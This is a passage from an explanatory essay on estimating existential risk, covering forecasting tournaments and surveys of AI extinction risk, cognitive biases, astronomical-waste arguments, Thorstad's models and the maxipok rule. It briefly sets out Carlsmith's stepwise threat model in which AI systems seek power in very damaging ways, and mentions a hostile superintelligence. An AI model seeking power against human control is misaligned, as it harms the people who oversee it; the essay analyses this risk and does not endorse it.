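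The underestimate of AI does affect the AI figure, though. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. For anyone who now thinks such AI is likely by 2070, the superforecasters' view implies a risk closer to 1 per cent than to 0.4 per cent.

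### Newer surveys

Surveys since the tournament have concentrated on AI. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. According to its *FAQ*, different respondents saw different wordings of the question about extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The median answer was 5 per cent for most wordings and 10 per cent for one.

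A much smaller survey in February 2026 polled attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median of 25 per cent, and a mean of 34 per cent, for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median is five times that of the AI researchers, but the outcome is broader, the question covers every cause, and many respondents chose their careers because they thought the risk was high. Their median date for an even chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033.

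Other recent surveys measure different things. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 per cent. Catastrophic harm can fall far short of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in November 2026, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. A person could hold that policy preference whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

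### One person's 10 per cent

Individual estimates get more attention than surveys. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. This is a far stronger claim than Ord's 1 in 10, which covers a century and includes catastrophes that people survive. The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.02 per cent by 2030 and 1.1 per cent by 2050.

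The estimate changed as news outlets repeated it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the words "more than". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, made it a flat 10 per cent and added the condition "without proper safeguards", while noting that Hubinger thought current risks were low. With that condition, the figure is the risk if people fail to act, rather than the overall risk.

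Scribner describes how such figures circulate as "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Some people use the term to mean extinction, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a figure of 10 to 20 per cent and added that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

Gold (2026), a software engineer, objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* to publishing such estimates at all. Gold argues that when a senior researcher says "10 per cent", the public assumes the figure is based on data or a tested model, as an epidemiologist's forecast would be. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

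He is right about how people hear such figures. Leaving out the number has a cost too, because two researchers who both speak of a "serious risk" may mean 1 per cent and 50 per cent, and nobody would notice that they disagree. A better remedy is to show where the number comes from. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, broke an argument about power-seeking AI into steps and gave each a probability. Hadshar lists the first four. Carlsmith gave 65 per cent to its becoming feasible by 2070 to build suitably capable systems, 80 per cent to strong incentives to use them, 40 per cent to safe versions being much harder to build, and 65 per cent to some systems seeking power in very damaging ways. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps, so the chance of all four is

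0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Further steps bring the chance of existential catastrophe down to 5 per cent. All these figures are still judgements, but a critic can now dispute the 40 per cent instead of the whole conclusion.

### Good stories and boring disasters

If most estimates are judgements, systematic errors in judgement could affect all of them. Bostrom's 2002 paper suggests one such error, which he called good-story bias. People get many of their ideas about the future from films and novels, so futures that make good stories feel more realistic than they should. For example, a film about heroes fighting off an invasion of robot warriors is more entertaining than one in which humanity suddenly dies out with no warning and no one left to replace it, although the second scenario may be far more probable.

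To correct for bias, Bostrom suggested raising the probability of dull scenarios and lowering that of dramatic ones. He thought this might also raise the total probability. It is harder to tell how bias affects estimates of the risk from AI. Films have made a machine uprising familiar, so people could overestimate its probability, but the humans in those films usually win, so people could also underestimate how badly it would end.

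### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky's chapter "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), applied several decades of psychology experiments to the subject. It discusses scope neglect, a failure to respond to the size of a problem. In one experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay for nets to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The first group considered 2,000 birds, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the third group offered only 10 per cent more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and choose an amount according to how that image makes them feel.

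Scope neglect would make extinction seem hardly worse than a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. It affects how much people care about a disaster, so it doesn't necessarily distort their estimate of how probable the disaster is.

The conjunction fallacy distorts probability estimates. People often judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although two events together can never be more likely than either alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its scenario was only one way the first group's could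 happen.

This bias should make a vivid extinction scenario seem too likely. In a related error, people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 52 per cent, which is higher than most people guess. An analyst can therefore overestimate the probability of every scenario on a list and still underestimate the probability that any of them will happen.

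| Bias | What people do | Likely effect on a risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Good-story bias | Favour futures that resemble fiction | Raises dramatic scenarios, lowers dull ones |
| Availability | Judge by how easily examples come to mind | Lowers risks that have never happened, raises those in the news |
| Conjunction fallacy | Find detailed stories more probable | Raises single scenarios |
| Neglect of alternatives | Underestimate the chance of at least one of many events | Lowers the total |
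| Anchoring | Stay close to a number they have just seen | Moves it towards that number |
| Confirmation bias | Look for support for what they believe | Keeps it where it started |
| Overconfidence | Treat uncertain beliefs as nearly certain | Pushes it towards 0 or 100 per cent |
| Scope neglect | Respond too little to the number of victims | Lowers concern, not probability |

### Whether the errors point one way

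Writers on existential risk have sometimes treated these biases as a reason to think that people underestimate the danger. When Bostrom reviewed the evidence in 2002, he found it ambiguous. About three quarters of motorists thought they were safer than the typical driver, and 94 per cent of sociologists in one survey thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. These findings suggest that people are too optimistic about themselves. But researchers widely believed that the public overestimates well-publicised dangers such as plane crashes, and one study found that people overestimated many common risks to their own health. Another concluded that the available data were consistent with the public judging risks more or less rationally. Bostrom added that even a proven bias about personal risks might not apply to how people judge the risk of extinction.

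The tournament's evidence is more direct and just as mixed. The clearest sign of underestimation is that both groups expected AI to progress slowly. The best evidence for overestimation comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. When the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower. Readers suggested that a percentage scale draws people towards answers between 1 and 99, the range of everyday percentages.

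An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the participants, because most experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A reader replied that even an effect a thousandth as strong would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. Until somebody repeats the test with experts, their median of 3 per cent might partly reflect the answer format.

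An analyst can do more by correcting for the error that a particular method invites than by raising or lowering every estimate by a standard amount, which these biases don't justify. For example, the analyst can ask the same experts for odds as well as percentages, or check a detailed scenario against a simpler one that contains it. Combining opinions also helps. On the tournament's short-run questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because many people's separate mistakes partly cancel out. This doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares, and people who have watched the same films or read the same 2008 survey may share quite a few.

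## Estimating how much would be lost

Calculating the expected loss from a risk requires estimating the severity of the outcome as well as its probability. For extinction, the severity depends mostly on people who do not exist yet.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would say that each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild and most of the history of civilisation may lie ahead. Counting only deaths gives the opposite result. With 8 billion people alive, the war with survivors kills 7.92 billion and total war kills another 80 million, so the first difference is 99 times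 the second.

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people instead of 99. The table shows how many of the participants who ranked the outcomes as Parfit did thought the step from catastrophe to extinction was the bigger one.

| What participants considered | British sample | American sample |
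|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| The outcomes, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| The outcomes, if survivors would reach a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

People apparently focus on the immediate victims unless something draws their attention to the future. The last row doesn't show that the public shares Parfit's view, because participants were told that the future would be wonderful, which is the part of his argument that a sceptic would question.

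Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent but thought the chance would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing extinction should be society's top priority. In one experiment, some participants first said how likely the deaths of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing them to deserve top priority. This lowered the threshold they then gave for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but it didn't lead them to rank preventing extinction any higher relative to health care or education. A short course in expected-value reasoning didn't change priorities either.

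### The cost of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to quantify the future that Parfit had in mind. He began with what is lost when humanity delays settling space. Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it, so each year of delay wastes resources that could have supported people.

The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own. Bostrom assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that future engineers could build computers around each one performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could run at once is then

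10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each lives for a century, a century's delay means losing 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences, he gave another version with 10 billion ordinary human beings around each star, in which a second's delay still means losing more than 10¹³ potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should choose safety over speed whenever they conflict, although this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. If humanity were otherwise certain to settle space and the settlements would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of that future. A 1 per cent risk of never settling space would lose the same amount in expectation. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he argued that one percentage point of existential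 risk outweighs a delay of over 10 million years. People can realistically speed up or slow down technology by only years or decades, which hardly matters by comparison.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss if humanity never settles space, whereas Bostrom's title referred to the loss from settling it late.

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up however many there are, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Bostrom thought the conclusion would still hold if these assumptions were relaxed somewhat, including by some discounting of later benefits. Whether it survives discounting depends a great deal on how far away the benefits are. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for roughly a 20,000th of its full value,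 which makes little difference to a number as large as 10³⁸. At 10,000 years, the factor is about 10⁻⁴⁴, and a century of 10³⁸ lives would count for less than one life today.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Bostrom's 2013 paper turned the size of the future into a value for reducing risk. Its cautious example leaves out space travel and simulated minds and has a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. If each lives for a century, the number of future lives is

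10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶

Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth as much as saving 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

The paper's larger example has 10⁵² lives, most of them simulated, and allows only a 1 per cent chance that this figure is right. The reduction in risk is a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying these gives

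10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

However, the paper gives the value as a hundred billion times that of a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰. Its inputs imply a figure ten billion times larger. The mistake does not change the conclusion, since either number exceeds anything else a person could hope to achieve. But when an error that large leaves the conclusion unchanged, the argument is also very hard to check against common sense.

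Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, applied the same reasoning to an actual project. He supposed that a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over the next century. He also supposed that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, which gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. The system would save

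1.6 × 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 8 × 10⁹ life-years

in expectation, at a cost of $2.50 each. By comparison, many governments will spend tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life. The low price comes almost entirely from future generations. If Matheny had counted only 8 billion living people with 40 years left each, the same system would have saved 160,000 life-years at $125,000 each.

Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* built on Matheny's work. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill later put the cost of early asteroid detection at 14 cents per life saved. These figures are much better founded than the one for 10⁵² lives, because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. But Matheny's calculation, like the 2013 ones, assumes that nothing else will destroy humanity for over a million years.

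### Whose loss counts

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead bases the case for reducing existential risk on four ethical claims: it matters that people exist in the future, each further period of flourishing adds no less value than the one before, future benefits should not be discounted, and we should maximise expected value even when the stakes are high and the chance of success is low. Beckstead concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority. Someone who rejects any one of these claims may reach a very different conclusion.

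The total view gives the most weight to future people. It ranks outcomes by their total well-being, so creating a happy person is good in much the same way as adding happy years to an existing life. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because of the future lives it prevents.

Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On these views, extinction harms only the people it kills, because people who never exist lose nothing. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of 6 billion people, or 240 billion years in total. He considered this loss similar in scale to those from world poverty, hunger and disease, so someone with this view might reasonably work on any of these problems.

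This view has several versions. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* distinguishes one that counts only people alive now from one that counts anyone who will exist whatever we decide. Under the narrower version, few victims of a disaster a hundred years away would count, because almost everyone alive today will already be dead. The wider version would count the harm to people killed by a bomb with a 1,000-year timer, but not the loss of the generations that would have followed them.

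A person-affecting view can also reverse the choice between safety and speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when

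(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The total view would have humanity wait millions of years to remove one percentage point of risk, while this calculation accepts a risk of 96 per cent to avoid dying of old age. The model is deliberately simple, and the paper's later versions often favour a delay so that safety can improve. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting standpoint only for this analysis and leaves out future generations, which is where the two calculations part ways.

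Suffering-focused views give special weight to preventing suffering. The most extreme is negative utilitarianism, and Leslie listed it among the dangers because it might seem to favour ending all life. More moderate versions can still condemn extinction for the pain and terror it would cause, but they don't treat the lost happiness as decisive, and they have to count the future suffering that extinction would prevent. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the future is good and a 40 per cent chance that it is equally bad. If happiness and suffering count the same, the expected value is positive:

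0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2

If suffering counts double, it becomes negative:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

Someone who accepts the second sum has more reason to improve the future than to make sure it happens. Even on the total view, the first sum reduces the value of survival to a fifth of what it would be if the future were certain to be good.

In 2003 Bostrom pointed out that value might lie in relationships, character or beauty as well as in welfare, and that a vast civilisation could have more of these too. In 2013 he gave reasons for preventing existential catastrophe that do not require utilitarianism. One is that we may have a duty to look after the civilisation earlier generations handed down and to pass it on. Another draws on the philosopher Robert Adams, who described the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes science, art and the search for a more just society, and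 extinction would leave that project unfinished.

These reasons will appeal to many people who find 10⁵² simulated lives hard to care about. But a duty to pass on an inheritance doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible heirs. Such a duty is a reason to take extinction very seriously, but it doesn't show that a tiny reduction in risk outweighs saving millions of people now.

The interests of living people may be enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports this, without longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future are a key moral priority. In an invented example, a programme cuts the chance of extinction in the next few years by 1 in 10,000, which saves an expected 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive. A country with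 4 per cent of the world's population would save 32,000 of its own citizens. If each gains 40 years of life, valued at $50,000 a year, the benefit to the country is $64 billion, without counting foreigners or people not yet born.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Beckstead's question about low-probability gambles troubles many people who accept the rest of the argument. Suppose a donor can either save a million lives for certain or pay for research that has a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of securing 10⁵² future lives. The research is worth 10¹² lives in expectation, a million times as much. To maximize expected value, the donor must let a million people die for a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this willingness to pursue tiny probabilities of enormous gains "fanaticism", and many take it as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning.

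One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but many small risks can add up to a large one. A factory might have 10 million parts, each with an independent 1 in 10 million chance of failing and destroying a town. An engineer who ignored every chance below one in a million would ignore all of the parts, although together they would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying the town. Other critics prefer decision rules that give extra weight to bad or uncertain results, but these may not always count against preventing extinction, which is itself a very bad result.

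In practice, nobody can measure a reduction in risk as small as 10⁻²⁰. Research that seems to lower the risk by that much might just as easily raise it, for instance by giving someone a dangerous idea. Ord and colleagues made a similar point about dropping a pencil, where the imaginary dangers of dropping it and of not dropping it cancel out. Without some evidence that a project does more good than harm, its supposed effect is still a guess after being multiplied by 10⁵².

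Defenders can avoid much of this by choosing better examples. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If that chance is a few per cent, and a large programme could remove a noticeable part of the danger this century, then neither probability is tiny. One donor's share of the programme may be tiny, but so is one voter's chance of deciding an election, and few people think that makes voting fanatical. This reply works for asteroid surveys and vaccines, but not for the 2013 example, in which the reduction in risk is 10⁻²⁰.

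### Why a higher risk may not help the argument

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, but still doubts that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, he considers what happens if humanity faces a new danger every century, rather than a single danger it has to survive once.

In the simplest model, each century that humanity survives has value v, the chance of extinction in each century is r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, through two (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

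V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20 per cent a century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as a single century, but if the risk is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If they survive, they gain the value of this century plus that of the future beyond it:

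v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The value of their action is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth:

f × r × v/r = fv

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it shortens the future being saved by the same factor. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v. With 10 billion lives in a century, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth a hundredth of a life.

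A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less the higher the risk is. Removing a tenth of a percentage point gains 0.001 × v/r, which is half a century's value when the risk is 0.2 per cent and a two-hundredth of a century's value when it is 20 per cent.

Most people would expect the opposite. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 strengthens the case for action if the only concern is people alive now. But if the danger is just as great in every later century, humanity has a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries and practically no chance of lasting a million.

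*High risk, low reward* then relaxes the model's assumptions. Future centuries may be worth more than this one because they have more people or better lives. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, or to the square or cube of that number.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
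|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Square | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cube | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

If the value of each century grows over time, the expected loss from extinction is much larger, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. Value might grow with the cube of time if a civilisation spread through space in every direction, though Thorstad doubts that it would expand so relentlessly. Assuming that today's efforts reduce the risk in all future centuries also adds little. If the risk is 20 per cent per century and every century has equal value, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, adds only five-ninths of the value of one century.

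### What happens to the large numbers

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses this reasoning to criticise published estimates. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ refers to the chance of surviving for the full billion years, which is 10 million centuries. If the risk is constant, even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

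which gives a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6.) Against a starting risk of 20 per cent, that is a reduction of about 100,000 times, maintained for a billion years. A change that sounded negligible turns out to be immense.

Bostrom's figure is correct on its own assumptions, however. If surviving this century gave humanity a 10 per cent chance of lasting the billion years, lowering this century's risk by one in 10 million would be enough to gain 10⁸ lives. The two writers disagree about what happens after the present danger has passed.

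Thorstad's second criticism is that estimates for one hazard leave out the others. He reworks a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which $250 billion reduces the risk of extinction from disease by 1 per cent of its size. They assumed 10 billion people living for a million years, or 10¹⁶ life-years. With the lowest risk in one of their models, 5 in 100,000 per century, the cost is

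$250 billion / (10¹⁶ × 0.00005 × 0.01) = $50 per life-year

That is cheaper than the best global health charities, for which Thorstad uses a benchmark of about $100 per life-year. But people saved from a plague may soon die in a war, so the estimate depends on the total risk from all hazards. If that risk is 20 per cent a century, and the spending helps only this century, the cost rises to $100,000 per life-year. If the total risk is 1 per cent, the cost is $5,000.

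His third criticism is that there may be far fewer future people than Bostrom and MacAskill assume. They multiply how many people the Earth can support by how long it will stay habitable, but birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, even though those countries could feed many more children. If the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, one projection gives only 20 to 30 billion more births. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk would then be worth at most 300 lives instead of 100 million.

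That projection extends today's birth rates over many centuries, but small groups with large families could eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too and that children often do not want large families as their parents did. He leaves out digital minds, which account for nearly all the lives in Bostrom's larger figures. The projection gives good reason to distrust estimates based on how many people the planet could hold, but it does not reliably predict how many will live in the next million years.

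Settling other stars doesn't remove the need for low risk either. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on a certain gain of 10,000 healthy years of life with spending it on a better chance of surviving the next millennium. In Tarsney's model, humanity then spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on survival does more good only if the later risk is below about 1.3 per cent a century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years developing each new planet before they move on, as Thorstad supposes, the later risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent a century.

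### The time of perils

Reducing a high risk has astronomical value only if the risk soon becomes low. Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control their power, and that those that survive it become much safer.

Suppose that the dangerous period lasts N centuries with a risk of r in each, and that afterwards the risk drops permanently to s. The safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s. To reach it, humanity has to survive this century and the N − 1 dangerous centuries that follow, so reducing this century's risk by a fraction f gains

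fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period and never exceeds fv. The part after it can be very large, but it shrinks quickly as N grows. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
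| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend almost everything on staying alive. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Ord estimates a 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe this century and an even chance that humanity avoids one forever. Together, these estimates imply that if humanity survives this century, it has a 60 per cent chance of surviving all later ones, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. For that to be true, the risk must fall steeply and the period of danger must be short.

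Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who will learn patience, prudence and concern for others. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a steep fall in risk, and tests it by considering what greater unity would achieve. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would take into account at most twenty times as many potential victims as before. This would be an improvement, but far smaller than the change assumed in the model.

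Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. They should therefore spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In his model, risk rises with consumption at first but can then fall towards zero. Some economists expect pollution to follow a similar path, called an environmental Kuznets curve. Faster growth may make humanity safer in the long run by getting it through the dangerous period sooner.

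Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available but objects that the greatest dangers come from new technology, not from consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. The model also assumes that society spends its money in the best possible way. In practice, each country would rather others paid to protect the world.

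Another hope is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach them all. This would work well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. A few colonies on Mars would protect much less against an engineered disease that travellers could carry, or against a hostile superintelligence. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years, which is too late to keep the dangerous period short.

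Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting one authority in charge of managing every other risk. This is a large omission because many people who expect the dangerous period to be short think AI will end it. Bostrom's 2026 paper mentions some ways AI could do so, such as helping countries avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. But a single authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also become a permanent dictatorship, which the definition of existential risk includes.

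The bounds on natural risk from the fossil record give some support to the idea that risk changes over time. If the risk is now 20 per cent a century, it cannot always have been that high, which counts against the simplest model as a description of the past. But we can't tell from this whether the present rise is a peak or the start of a permanently dangerous age.

Defenders also argue that they don't have to prove that safer times are coming. Suppose someone gives only a 1 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, with two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent, and otherwise expects 20 per cent forever. The value of the same reduction is

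0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 1.7v

or 17 times what it would be without that chance. If the later risk were one in a million per century, the value would be about 160v. The same thing happens when people are unsure about a constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the Stern Review's 0.1 per cent a year at least ten times too high. At 0.1 per cent, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and at 0.01 per cent about 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally plausible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018 per cent, much closer to Ng's figure.

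This is a strong reply to the claim that Thorstad's model settles the matter. A reduction in risk can be worth a great deal even if the time of perils is unlikely to end soon. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* goes further and argues that even a hundredfold cut in the value would not matter, because a 0.01 per cent chance of 10⁵² future people still makes a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ worth 10²⁸ lives. But that version brings back the fanaticism that the more careful defenders were trying to avoid. The chance of safer times also has to be a chance of reaching them soon. If they begin only after 50 centuries at 20 per cent risk per century, a 1 per cent chance of them adds less than a ten-thousandth of v, even with the lowest later risk in the table.

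## Choosing which actions come first

After estimating how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would destroy, an analyst still has to choose among actions such as asteroid surveys, vaccines and treaties. Governments already have methods for managing ordinary risks, but Bostrom's 2002 paper lists several features of existential risks that make those methods ineffective.

### Where ordinary risk management fails

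Trial and error can't work against extinction, so precautions have to succeed the first time. Countries and companies also have a weak incentive to fund them, because protection against existential risk is a global public good that benefits everyone, including those who refuse to pay. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the people now alive. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population gets about $5 billion of that benefit, so it loses by paying for the programme alone, and every country would rather another one paid. A company can't sell the protection either, because it can't withhold it from people who don't buy.

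Future generations may have the most to gain. If the programme is worth another $1,000 billion to people not yet born, they would gladly cover its whole cost, but they cannot pay, vote or bargain. Even a world government would spend too little on such programmes if it served only its living citizens.

### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom proposed a rule for setting priorities, which he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He meant it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and accepted that morality has other aims. Existential risks have not yet hurt anyone, so working on them is less satisfying than helping a person in front of you. He feared that effort would go to "feel-good projects" instead.

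Maxipok sounds like maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, but it leads to different choices. Bostrom's example is a bubble of vacuum decay that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case of every action. Someone following maximin can compare actions only by how pleasant the remaining time would be, so the sensible thing would be to "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". The bubble doesn't affect choices under maxipok, because it lowers the chance of an okay outcome by the same proportion whatever anyone does.

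Maxipok is closer to maximising expected value. If all okay outcomes are equally good and all existential catastrophes are worth nothing, the two rules always lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices when some okay outcomes are better than others, as with these invented options.

| Option | Chance of an okay outcome | Average value of okay outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
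| Do nothing | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| Stockpile vaccines | 92% | 100 | 92 |
| Agree fairer rules for settling space | 90% | 110 | 99 |
| Set up a harsh world government | 95% | 80 | 76 |

A person following maxipok would choose the world government, which has the lowest expected value of the four, while someone maximising expected value would choose the rules for settling space, which do not make survival more likely.

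### Futures between okay and lost

MacAskill thinks such disagreements matter in practice. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill 2025), he suggests that even if humanity survives, it will probably get a future only a small fraction as good as it could have been. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, the research group behind MacAskill's series, develops this into an argument against maxipok. It splits the value of an action into two parts:

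Gain in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The letter x stands for the action and b for a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money. The term before the plus sign is the value from making survival more likely, and the term after it is the value from making the future better if humanity survives.

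In the paper's main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and lower the value of the whole future by 5 per cent. If the future is worth 100, setting up this government gains

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

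Maxipok favours the government anyway, because it takes only the first part into account.

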